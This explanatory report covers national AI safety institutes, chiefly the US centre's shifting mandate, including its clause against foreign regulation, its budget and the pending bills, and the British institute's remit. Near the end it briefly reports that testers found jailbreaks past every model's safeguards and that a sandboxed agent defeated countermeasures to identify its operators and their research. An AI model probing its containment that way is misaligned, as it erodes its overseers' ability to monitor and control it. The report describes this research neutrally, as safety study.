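# National AI safety institutes: their mandates and their stance on foreign AI regulation

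## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. About a dozen governments now have one, though several leave "safety" out of the name and some leave out "institute". Most are small, and they depend on technical staff. With one large exception, the EU AI Office in Brussels, they cannot order a company to do anything. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

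Developers sell the same model in many countries, so one country's rules on testing or release soon affect companies in another. An institute may have instructions about such foreign rules, opinions of its own, or neither. Its government may also be opposing the same rules through a different ministry.

### Origins in November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued for state testing of AI a week before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations building it. Because they had reasons to compete for the best model soonest, he argued, the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone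 could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. The institute was meant to let the state learn what the models could do before it wrote laws for them.

The UK government turned an existing team, the £100 million taskforce it had announced that April, into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the last day of the summit. In its launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would test new models before and after release, and included endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The German government was less enthusiastic, saying only that it was "interestedly taking notice".

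A day earlier, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) had announced the American institute, to be housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no regulatory role. Its tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. It would also coordinate with the British institute and support the work President Biden had assigned to the department in an executive order that week.

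Japan followed in February 2024. The European Union set up its AI Office that year, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, France and India announced bodies in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. The first two institutes have since changed names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In this report, "the US centre" refers to it under any of its names.

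### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in autumn 2024. All three were part of government and had a core staff of technical specialists. They worked on the safety of advanced models and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. None had regulatory powers, which the paper describes as an advantage because it spared the institutes bureaucracy and political fights.

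One paper divided the work of AI safety institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Research meant finding out what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards were the guidelines and protocols through which institutes tried to influence how companies and governments behave. Cooperation covered exchanges between governments, companies and academics, including the summits and an international scientific report on AI risks. Evaluation, the structured testing of a model, was part of all three. It was the main focus of the research, it informed the standards, and it was what institutes most wanted to share.

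Much of this was still only planned. Of the three, only the British institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development itself. Araujo and colleagues also recorded that some critics thought the institutes neglected bias and fairness, while others thought the focus on safety would hold back national industry. The EU AI Office fitted the pattern badly from the start, because it enforces a law as well as testing models.

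### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer has finished a model that might help an attacker break into hospital computer networks. Four different things can happen next, and an institute may be involved in any of them.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, lists a system's ability to "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker" among the properties worth testing. One way to measure this is to recruit volunteers of similar skill, give half of them the model and the other half ordinary search tools, and have everyone attack the same practice network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6 of 40 succeed without the model and 18 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 15% to 45%, and specialists call the difference of 30 percentage points uplift. With groups this small, the margin of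 error is about 19 points either way, so the true uplift could plausibly be anything from 11 to 49 points. The test estimates uplift but doesn't settle how much is too much.

A standard for such tests would fix who takes part, how many, for how long, and whether the model's safeguards stay on. Without one, a laboratory that recruits beginners for an afternoon and one that recruits security students for a fortnight will report different figures for the same model, and neither will be wrong. The US centre is now at the drafting stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on this kind of test, opened for public comment in November, and the comment period runs to February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US executive branch has used for AI since September.) Such a document is binding only if a law or contract refers to it.

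A legislature can regulate a model's release. It might ban the sale of any model that raises an attacker's success rate by more than 20 points, and empower an authority to demand test results and fine developers who ignore the limit. Choosing that limit requires a judgement about how much danger the public should bear, which experiments cannot settle. In its founding paper, the UK government kept such judgements out of its institute's remit, stating that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Testing and regulation are not always separated in other industries. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) draws a contrast with the US road safety agency, which both crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards.

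Finally, two governments can negotiate over the release rule. If a neighbouring country adopts the 20-point limit and applies it to foreign developers, a developer's home government may call it a technical barrier to trade, meaning a product rule that obstructs imports more than its legitimate aim requires. The home government may ask the neighbour to accept tests done in the developer's country, or threaten tariffs. Trade officials handle these negotiations and may cite an institute's figures, but they are bargaining over what each side will concede.

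Distinguishing between the four prevents some common mistakes. For example, scientists can help a foreign regulator design a better test without endorsing the limit it is used to enforce, and a government can accept the test while opposing the limit.

### Where a mandate is written down

An institute's mandate is the set of tasks its government has formally given it. The mandate can be set out in a statute, an executive order, a ministerial statement or just a web page, and some of these last much longer than others.

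A mandate set by statute is the hardest to change, because a legislature has to vote on it. The EU AI Office gets its powers over developers from a statute, the EU's AI Act. The US centre has no such statute. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre's long list of uncodified responsibilities and a bill in the House of Representatives that would write its role into law. Codifying a role protects it from a hostile administration, but also makes a badly designed role slow to correct.

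A president can issue an executive order alone, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025. An executive order also cannot change a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that the order applied directly to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. To change the definition of AI in federal law, Trump could only tell an adviser to draft proposed legislation within 60 days.

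Ministerial statements are even easier to change. The science secretary presented the British institute's founding paper to Parliament, and a successor can replace it with another. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also used a ministerial statement to reset the American body's tasks in June 2025, making it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems.

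The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has nearly the same sentence as Lutnick's announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI". That edit was harmless, but in May 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with three companies without explanation. It is therefore safer to keep a dated copy of any web page used as the source for a mandate.

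### What a voluntary agreement can and cannot do

An institute without legal powers relies on voluntary agreements, under which developers let its staff test their models. This often happens before the public can use a model, which is known as pre-deployment access. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, describes how the testing works. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model could do for an attacker who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The findings help developers improve their products and help the government understand what the models can do. By that time, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some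 of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the commerce secretary's new directives, which shows that the terms can change for political reasons.

Developers have reasons to agree to testing. Governments hold secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no company can test against alone. Araujo and colleagues also suggest that a company that refuses may invite compulsory rules. Still, a company can refuse, delay, or offer a few days when the evaluators wanted weeks. Press reports in 2024 claimed that developers were withholding early access from the British institute, but the institute denied this.

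After testing a model, the institute cannot make the developer fix a fault, postpone a launch or pay a fine. In the United States, according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre. In 2026 the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested at least one of them only days before, but the decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department and the centre had little influence on it.

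Such a body can still have an effect. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, yet documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have each published alongside their models list vulnerabilities it found. Developers usually want to know about flaws in their safeguards. The arrangement is weakest when the finding is unwelcome, for instance when the only remedy is to hold back a product that a rival is about to match. Sunak seems to have expected this. At the institute's launch, he said that binding requirements would probably be needed in time, Bracknell News reported. Three years later, the American approach still relies on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for working with them, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

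### Three tests of a stance on foreign law

An institute can appear to support or oppose another country's AI law depending on whether one looks at the text of its mandate, its own public statements, or the conduct of the rest of its government.

In an invented example, Sudmark passes a law that limits attacker uplift to 20 points and applies it to developers in neighbouring Norland. The mandate of Norland's institute is a ministerial statement under which it tests models and advises ministers. The statement does not mention foreign law. Sudmark's regulator asks for technical comments, and the institute's director publishes a short note. The director writes that the test is well designed, but that with 40 people in each group, a measured uplift of 30 points cannot reliably show that a model is over the limit. The note does not discuss whether there should be a limit. In the same week, Norland's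 trade minister calls the law a barrier to trade and threatens a tariff on Sudmark's cars.

Based on its mandate alone, Norland's AI institute has no stance on Sudmark's law. Its one public statement is helpful about the method but does not address the law. Norland's government as a whole is plainly hostile to the law. It would therefore be false to report that the institute opposes the law or that Norland has no objection to it.

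Suppose a new minister adds a line to the mandate telling the institute to resist foreign rules that burden Norland's companies. The institute's mandate is now to oppose such rules, but the director's note hasn't changed and the staff may go on testing models as before. The new line is good evidence of what the minister wants. Evidence that the institute has acted on it would be a submission to Sudmark's regulator, a speech, or a seat at the trade talks.

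## The United States: a testing centre also told to oppose foreign regulation

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it six tasks. The sixth is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre has since been renamed again, but the wording of this task is unchanged.

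### The mandate at three dates

In May 2024, as governments met in Seoul, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision that explained the institute's purpose more fully than its founding announcement had. Its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute would test advanced models for potential and emerging risks, write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their risks, and carry out technical research. Most of the problems it hoped to fix were scientific, such as the lack of standard metrics for frontier models and the poor state of testing methods.

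That document presents foreign governments as partners. Raimondo announced plans for a network of institutes and wanted "the rules of the road on AI" to come from societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust. So in 2024 the institute already had a political aim abroad, which was to shape AI rules with allies. The document contains no concern that allies might write too many rules.

Lutnick's list of June 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, is very different. The table compares it with the earlier mandate (the founding announcement and the strategic vision combined) and the text on the centre's web page in November 2026.

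| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Test advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones | Same, with "SI" for "AI" | Narrowed in 2025 |
| Guidelines | Cover evaluation and the reduction of risks | Cover the measurement and improvement of security | Same, with "SI" | Narrowed in 2025 |
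| Technical standards | Help develop standards for safety, security and testing | Help industry develop voluntary standards | Same, naming "NIST staff" in place of a NIST laboratory | Reworded twice |
| Agreements with developers | Work closely with industry | Establish voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Same, with "SI" | Made explicit in 2025 |
| Research | Perform and coordinate technical research | Facilitate collaborative research with industry | Same, with "SI" | Reworded in 2025 |
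| Work with other agencies | Support coordination on AI safety in general terms | Develop and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence officials | Same | Made specific in 2025 |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Help develop standards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Dropped in 2025 |
| Test environments for researchers | Provide them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Dropped in 2025 |
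| Foreign institutes | Help launch a network with them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Dropped in 2025 |
| Rival countries' AI | Not mentioned | Compare American and adversary systems; track the adoption of foreign ones | Same, with "SI" | Added in 2025 |
| Hidden flaws in adversaries' AI | Not mentioned | Look for backdoors and malign foreign influence | Same, with "SI" | Added in 2025 |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guard against burdensome and unnecessary rules on American technologies | Same words | Added in 2025, kept in 2026 |
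| International standards | Cooperate with partners | Ensure US dominance | Same, with "SI" | Added in 2025 |

In June 2025, Lutnick added four tasks, all concerning other countries. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as "more or less the same". That is fair for testing, guidelines and agreements, but not for the international work, where instructions about competing with foreign countries replaced the plan to cooperate with foreign institutes.

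The deletions are harder to interpret than the additions, because Raimondo published a strategy and Lutnick only a short list, which may omit work the centre still does. The mandate no longer mentions foreign institutes, but Transformer reported in July 2026 that the centre still has a memorandum of understanding with the British institute on sharing research and model testing.

The centre's testing task also became narrower. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 wording, "potential and emerging risks", clearly covered an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. That risk is not on the new list, although "such as" means the list is not exhaustive.

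### The "Super Intelligence" order

The centre's second name change followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the executive order of 29 September. President Trump signed it hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss AI risks. The order's stated reason is that "artificial intelligence" understates what frontier systems can now do. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives another reason, that the public had turned against AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

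The order does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. Lutnick's 2025 statement can therefore stay on the Commerce Department's website under its original title, and an agreement with a developer does not need amending just because it contains the letters "AI".

The centre tests the same systems as before its name changed. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition of SI, which is whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, so even an email spam filter qualifies. Researchers normally reserve the word "superintelligence" for a theoretical machine that surpasses people in every field, so a foreign official seeing the new name for the first time could easily misunderstand the centre's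 job.

That could change, because the draft legislation that Trump requested must come with an assessment of whether a definition of SI should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a different definition, the new term would begin to change the scope of the centre's work.

According to *Super Intelligence*, the Commerce Department's web page about the order, the department is updating its communications to include the term. By 12 October, officials were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts innovation before standards, the reverse of the old name.

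NIST's page on the current mandate contains one other edit. Lutnick's statement twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on standards, and the page replaces both mentions with "NIST staff". The clause on foreign regulation needed no editing because it refers to "American technologies" and does not contain the term "AI".

### What the clause covers

"American technologies" covers more than AI, so the clause, read literally, would let the centre speak against a foreign rule on cloud computing or chips. The rest of the list is about AI systems, though, which suggests that Lutnick meant something narrower.

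The clause also applies to foreign governments in general, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union as well as China. Two other tasks on Lutnick's list single out "adversary" systems. In practice the clause matters most for allies, because American developers sell more freely in their markets and have more to lose from their rules.

The words "burdensome" and "unnecessary" narrow the task. The centre is to guard against regulation that is both, so a burdensome rule that addresses a real danger would seem to fall outside its remit. But neither the statement nor the web page gives criteria for either word. For the hypothetical 20-point limit on attacker uplift, the centre could work out the burden from how many volunteers the test needs, how long it takes and what it costs a developer to run. Whether the limit is unnecessary depends on how much danger is acceptable, which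 the centre's tests cannot settle.

Lutnick gave the centre no tools for opposing foreign regulation. It cannot file a trade complaint or threaten a tariff, and his statement does not name a particular foreign law for it to oppose. It can talk to foreign officials, comment on their drafts and attend their meetings, though its staff may or may not have done so because of the clause.

### The case for the clause

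Lutnick gave a reason for the reorganisation as a whole rather than for the sixth task specifically, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said the renamed centre would apply the Commerce Department's "vast scientific and industrial expertise" to systems built in the United States and abroad.

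Together, these points form an argument that the government should let the model testers it employs speak for American firms when a foreign ministry proposes a rule that the evidence does not support. If officials present ordinary restrictions as safety measures, these testers are best placed to notice because they know which dangers are real.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, rests on the same view of regulation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, a foreign law that binds American developers undoes part of the policy. A developer that must satisfy the strictest large market will often build one product to that market's rules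 and sell it everywhere, including in the United States.

Industry groups also want the centre to have influence abroad. Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) includes an endorsement from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body. The association calls NIST's international influence "unmatched", describes the agency as uniquely positioned to write the guidance and benchmarks that AI development needs, and wants Congress to strengthen both NIST and the centre. However, the Senate bill it was endorsing does not task the centre with opposing foreign rules, so the statement is good evidence that industry wants American technical influence but much weaker evidence that it wants the centre to lobby against those rules.

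The clause also has a practical advantage, because someone who has run dozens of evaluations can explain why a foreign test measures the wrong thing. A trade negotiator can complain that the test is expensive but usually cannot explain what is wrong with its design. A badly designed test wastes the foreign regulator's time as much as the developer's, and the regulator may well be glad to hear about it from a government laboratory rather than from the company being tested.

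### The case against it

Most published criticism of the centre concerns its independence in general. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists expressed hope to the Associated Press that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy on such powerful technology. Two people familiar with discussions in the House Science Committee told Transformer that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with the centre's priority of ensuring safety. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason.

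The clause sharpens that conflict. Suppose the centre finds that a new American model gives inexperienced attackers a large advantage. A foreign regulator would need that kind of finding to justify a strict rule, but the centre is mandated to guard against strict rules that are unnecessary. Its scientists may still report the result honestly. But a foreign government that receives a *reassuring* result cannot easily tell whether it is an impartial measurement or an argument against regulation.

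The centre's small size is another difficulty. It has little money, few staff and five other tasks, several of which it is better equipped to perform than anyone else in the government. Working on foreign consultations takes evaluators away from testing, and the United States already has trade officials whose job is to contest foreign rules.

The objection about credibility is stronger than the practical argument for the clause, because the centre could give expert advice without it. It could still lend a specialist to trade negotiators or send technical comments to a foreign regulator that asked for them. The clause publicly commits the centre to one side. This helps a commerce secretary who wants to show American companies that the government supports them, but it reduces the trust that makes the centre's technical comments useful.

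### Testing under three names

Testing continued through both name changes. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after a model's release. The renegotiated terms had to fit both Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that deals with AI and national security.

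The centre's total of more than 40 evaluations by that month includes all its work since its foundation, not only its work under the Trump administration. The total does not measure how thorough the tests were.

Other work in 2026 looks much like what Raimondo had promised in her strategy. In March the centre joined with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping the data confidential. It began helping the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to evaluate AI systems. It started an initiative on standards for AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and asked for public comment on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. The centre also did work under its new tasks, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. But that month,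 according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

Executive Order 14409, also issued in June, gave responsibility for frontier models mainly to other agencies and does not name the centre. It called for a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency design the process, and they consult the Commerce Department only through the director of NIST.

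Developers that join the scheme may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Joining is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise licensing or compulsory clearance. The order does not guarantee the centre a part in the scheme. This fits the centre's mandate in one respect, because Lutnick had told it to lead *unclassified* evaluations and the new process is classified. But the May agreements had just allowed for testing in classified settings, and the centre had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. According to later press reports, the centre does have a part in the scheme, and one report relayed by Transformer called that part "crucial".

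### Directors and staff

The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who appeared in that role at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank (transcribed in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Turnover became a problem in 2026. In April the centre hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

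Chris Fall took over and oversaw the May agreements. During the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, he was briefed on the models' capabilities and held technical meetings with the company, but more senior officials settled the matter. He resigned in July after three months, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters, according to the Taiwanese report *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (TechNews, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent director in early November.

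Leadership below the top has been steadier. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July 2026. The centre remains small, with less than a third of the British institute's staff. It may also be losing senior staff to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move there.

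The director matters more at this centre than at a body with legal powers, because developers take part by choice and other agencies can ignore the centre's findings. Much of its influence therefore depends on whether they will listen to its director. A director who lasts four days or three months has no time to earn their trust, and an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has little.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

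The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million. Both figures are correct because they count different things.

The lower figure is the money Congress provides. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal government technology. The centre receives the loan over two years, so it adds $5 million a year and brings the yearly total to about $15 million.

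The two outlets' comparisons with Britain confirm that they differ only on whether to count the loan. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, which implies a little under $90 million, so the two agree fairly well about Britain.

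The $10 million figure is the better measure of how secure the centre is. The institute had the same amount in 2024, before it took on the four extra tasks, and a loan that runs out after two years is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

Some members of Congress want to provide much more. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 press release from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, includes a description by one supporter of the draft of efforts to secure additional money for the centre in fiscal 2027. Obernolte called a proposed authorisation of $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. According to Transformer, the obstacle was a procedural rule that barred a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case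 $20 million. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

### The bills that would put the centre into law

Three proposals from 2026 would replace Lutnick's list with a list in statute. None of them contains the task of guarding against foreign regulation.

The earliest is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. According to MeriTalk, the Senate Commerce Committee passed a version of it by voice vote in 2024, when the Biden-era institute still existed. The bill would make it the centre's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It would also give the centre 17 functions, which include attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and listing the occupations that most need training.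 The bill would bring back standards for AI-generated content, which Lutnick left out, and cooperation with "counterpart international institutions".

Elsewhere, the Senate bill instructs the under secretary of commerce who heads NIST to seek coalitions with like-minded governments and, through them, to "advocate for international approaches to governance of artificial intelligence that promote innovation". This is milder than Lutnick's clause, because it directs an official to persuade allies to take a light approach, whereas the clause directs the centre to guard against a heavy one. As long as the head of NIST is also acting director of the centre, one person would hold both jobs, but the bill keeps the duties separate. Its one study of regulatory obstacles covers *federal* statutes and regulations, not foreign ones.

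The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is shorter and closer to what the centre does now. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on 18 June, according to the House record, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The director would evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, make voluntary agreements with developers, and help NIST's laboratories develop standards. The director could also share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. The bill would give the director no power to regulate or to make or enforce rules, and it would bar American governments at every level from using information supplied by a developer to regulate that developer's activity.

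The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, which has the same initials as its second. The bill's entry for the statute's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security", apparently by mistake. The centre and its statutory mandate would expire five years after enactment.

The third text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would give the centre 27 duties and $100 million a year for three years. Under one duty, the centre would license the independent organisations that audit frontier developers, review their reports and refer problems to the attorney general, which would make it something close to a regulator. Under another, it would coordinate American participation in international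 forums on AI standards, evaluations and governance, in consultation with the secretary of state. This duty does not specify what position the centre should take on foreign regulation. The draft also calls for American "leadership" in international standards, rather than the "dominance" in Lutnick's list.

| Proposal | The centre's role | Nearest provision on foreign governments | Task of opposing foreign regulation |
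|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Voluntary best practices and testing methods | The head of NIST promotes pro-innovation governance through coalitions | Not among the centre's functions |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Evaluation and voluntary agreements, with no regulatory power | The director may cooperate with institutes in non-adversary countries | Not mentioned |
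| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Evaluation, plus licensing of outside auditors | The centre coordinates US participation in international forums | Not among the centre's duties |

The AI Security and Innovation Act leaves out the task of opposing foreign regulation but would not forbid it. The act would let the director take any other action needed for the centre's general purposes, which include ensuring continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. A commerce secretary who thought foreign rules threatened that leadership could cite this provision to reissue the old instruction. The instruction would then depend on an interpretation that Congress or a later secretary could dispute. Critics of the instruction would benefit from that change, but less than they would from a prohibition.

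No proposal is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills to suit House committees. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. Obernolte suggested that the bills might be recombined into one for a vote in December.

### A regulator in the same department

The part of the draft on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The Act would do much more than codify a testing centre. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license outside organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that did not comply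 could face civil or criminal penalties. WLRN's account contains nothing about opposing regulation abroad.

By early December Trahan had revised the bill, and Transformer counted it among three major proposals for a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. All three would let the government block dangerous models. As reported, none of them addresses the task of opposing foreign regulation, so Lutnick's instruction would remain in effect alongside the new regulator until a secretary withdrew it.

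That would put the department in an awkward position, because one of its offices could hold back an American model on safety grounds while another still had orders to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of the same technology. The two are compatible in principle, since the clause objects only to *unnecessary* rules. But a foreign government with a similar approval requirement could cite the American one in its defence, and the centre would have to explain why the requirement was necessary in the United States but not in the EU or South Korea.

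## The United Kingdom: an institute that advises and does not regulate

The British institute has no instruction on foreign regulation like Lutnick's. Its founding paper of November 2023 mentions other countries' AI laws once, in a list of tools its researchers might build. One was a method for checking whether a system complies with "the UK's or other countries' regulatory frameworks". Such a tool would help a developer obey a foreign law even if the British government opposed that law.

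### The founding mission

The UK government made it the institute's mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff were to test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between developers, governments and the public.

The passage on regulation begins, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." But it adds that the institute would provide "foundational insights to our governance regime" and help Britain regulate AI in an evidence-based and proportionate way. So the government wanted advice that ministers could use when they wrote rules. It therefore defined an evaluation as an assessment that does not pass or fail a system or set conditions for its release.

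The government also promised to share results with other countries where developers would release the models, when it could do so safely. A foreign regulator might therefore use British findings to enforce its own law without the institute needing an opinion on that law.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. He explained the change ten days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security agencies, and would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come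 from". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he had given the instruction for this testing role.

Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech. He told Parliament that other programmes in his department, including one that supports ways of making AI systems fairer, would deal with bias. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." He told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

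The table compares that claim with the founding paper and with the institute's later work.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's announcements, 2025 | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Priority for testing | Central | Trends Report, December 2025; tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| Safeguards against misuse | Priority for testing | Not mentioned | Trends Report; current research area |
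| Loss of human control | Priority for testing | Kept, as a risk for the future | Current research on alignment, control and autonomy |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Priority for testing | Not mentioned | Current research on "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority for testing | Excluded | Not among the research areas the institute lists |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added | Criminal misuse team |

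Most of the testing continued. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of tests, from before and after the renaming. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, grew roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

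Research on loss of control also continued after the institute changed its name. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, on the institute's own research platform. Despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment concerns what a model can learn about the people testing it, which has little to do with crime or foreign spies but is the kind of surprise described in the founding paper.

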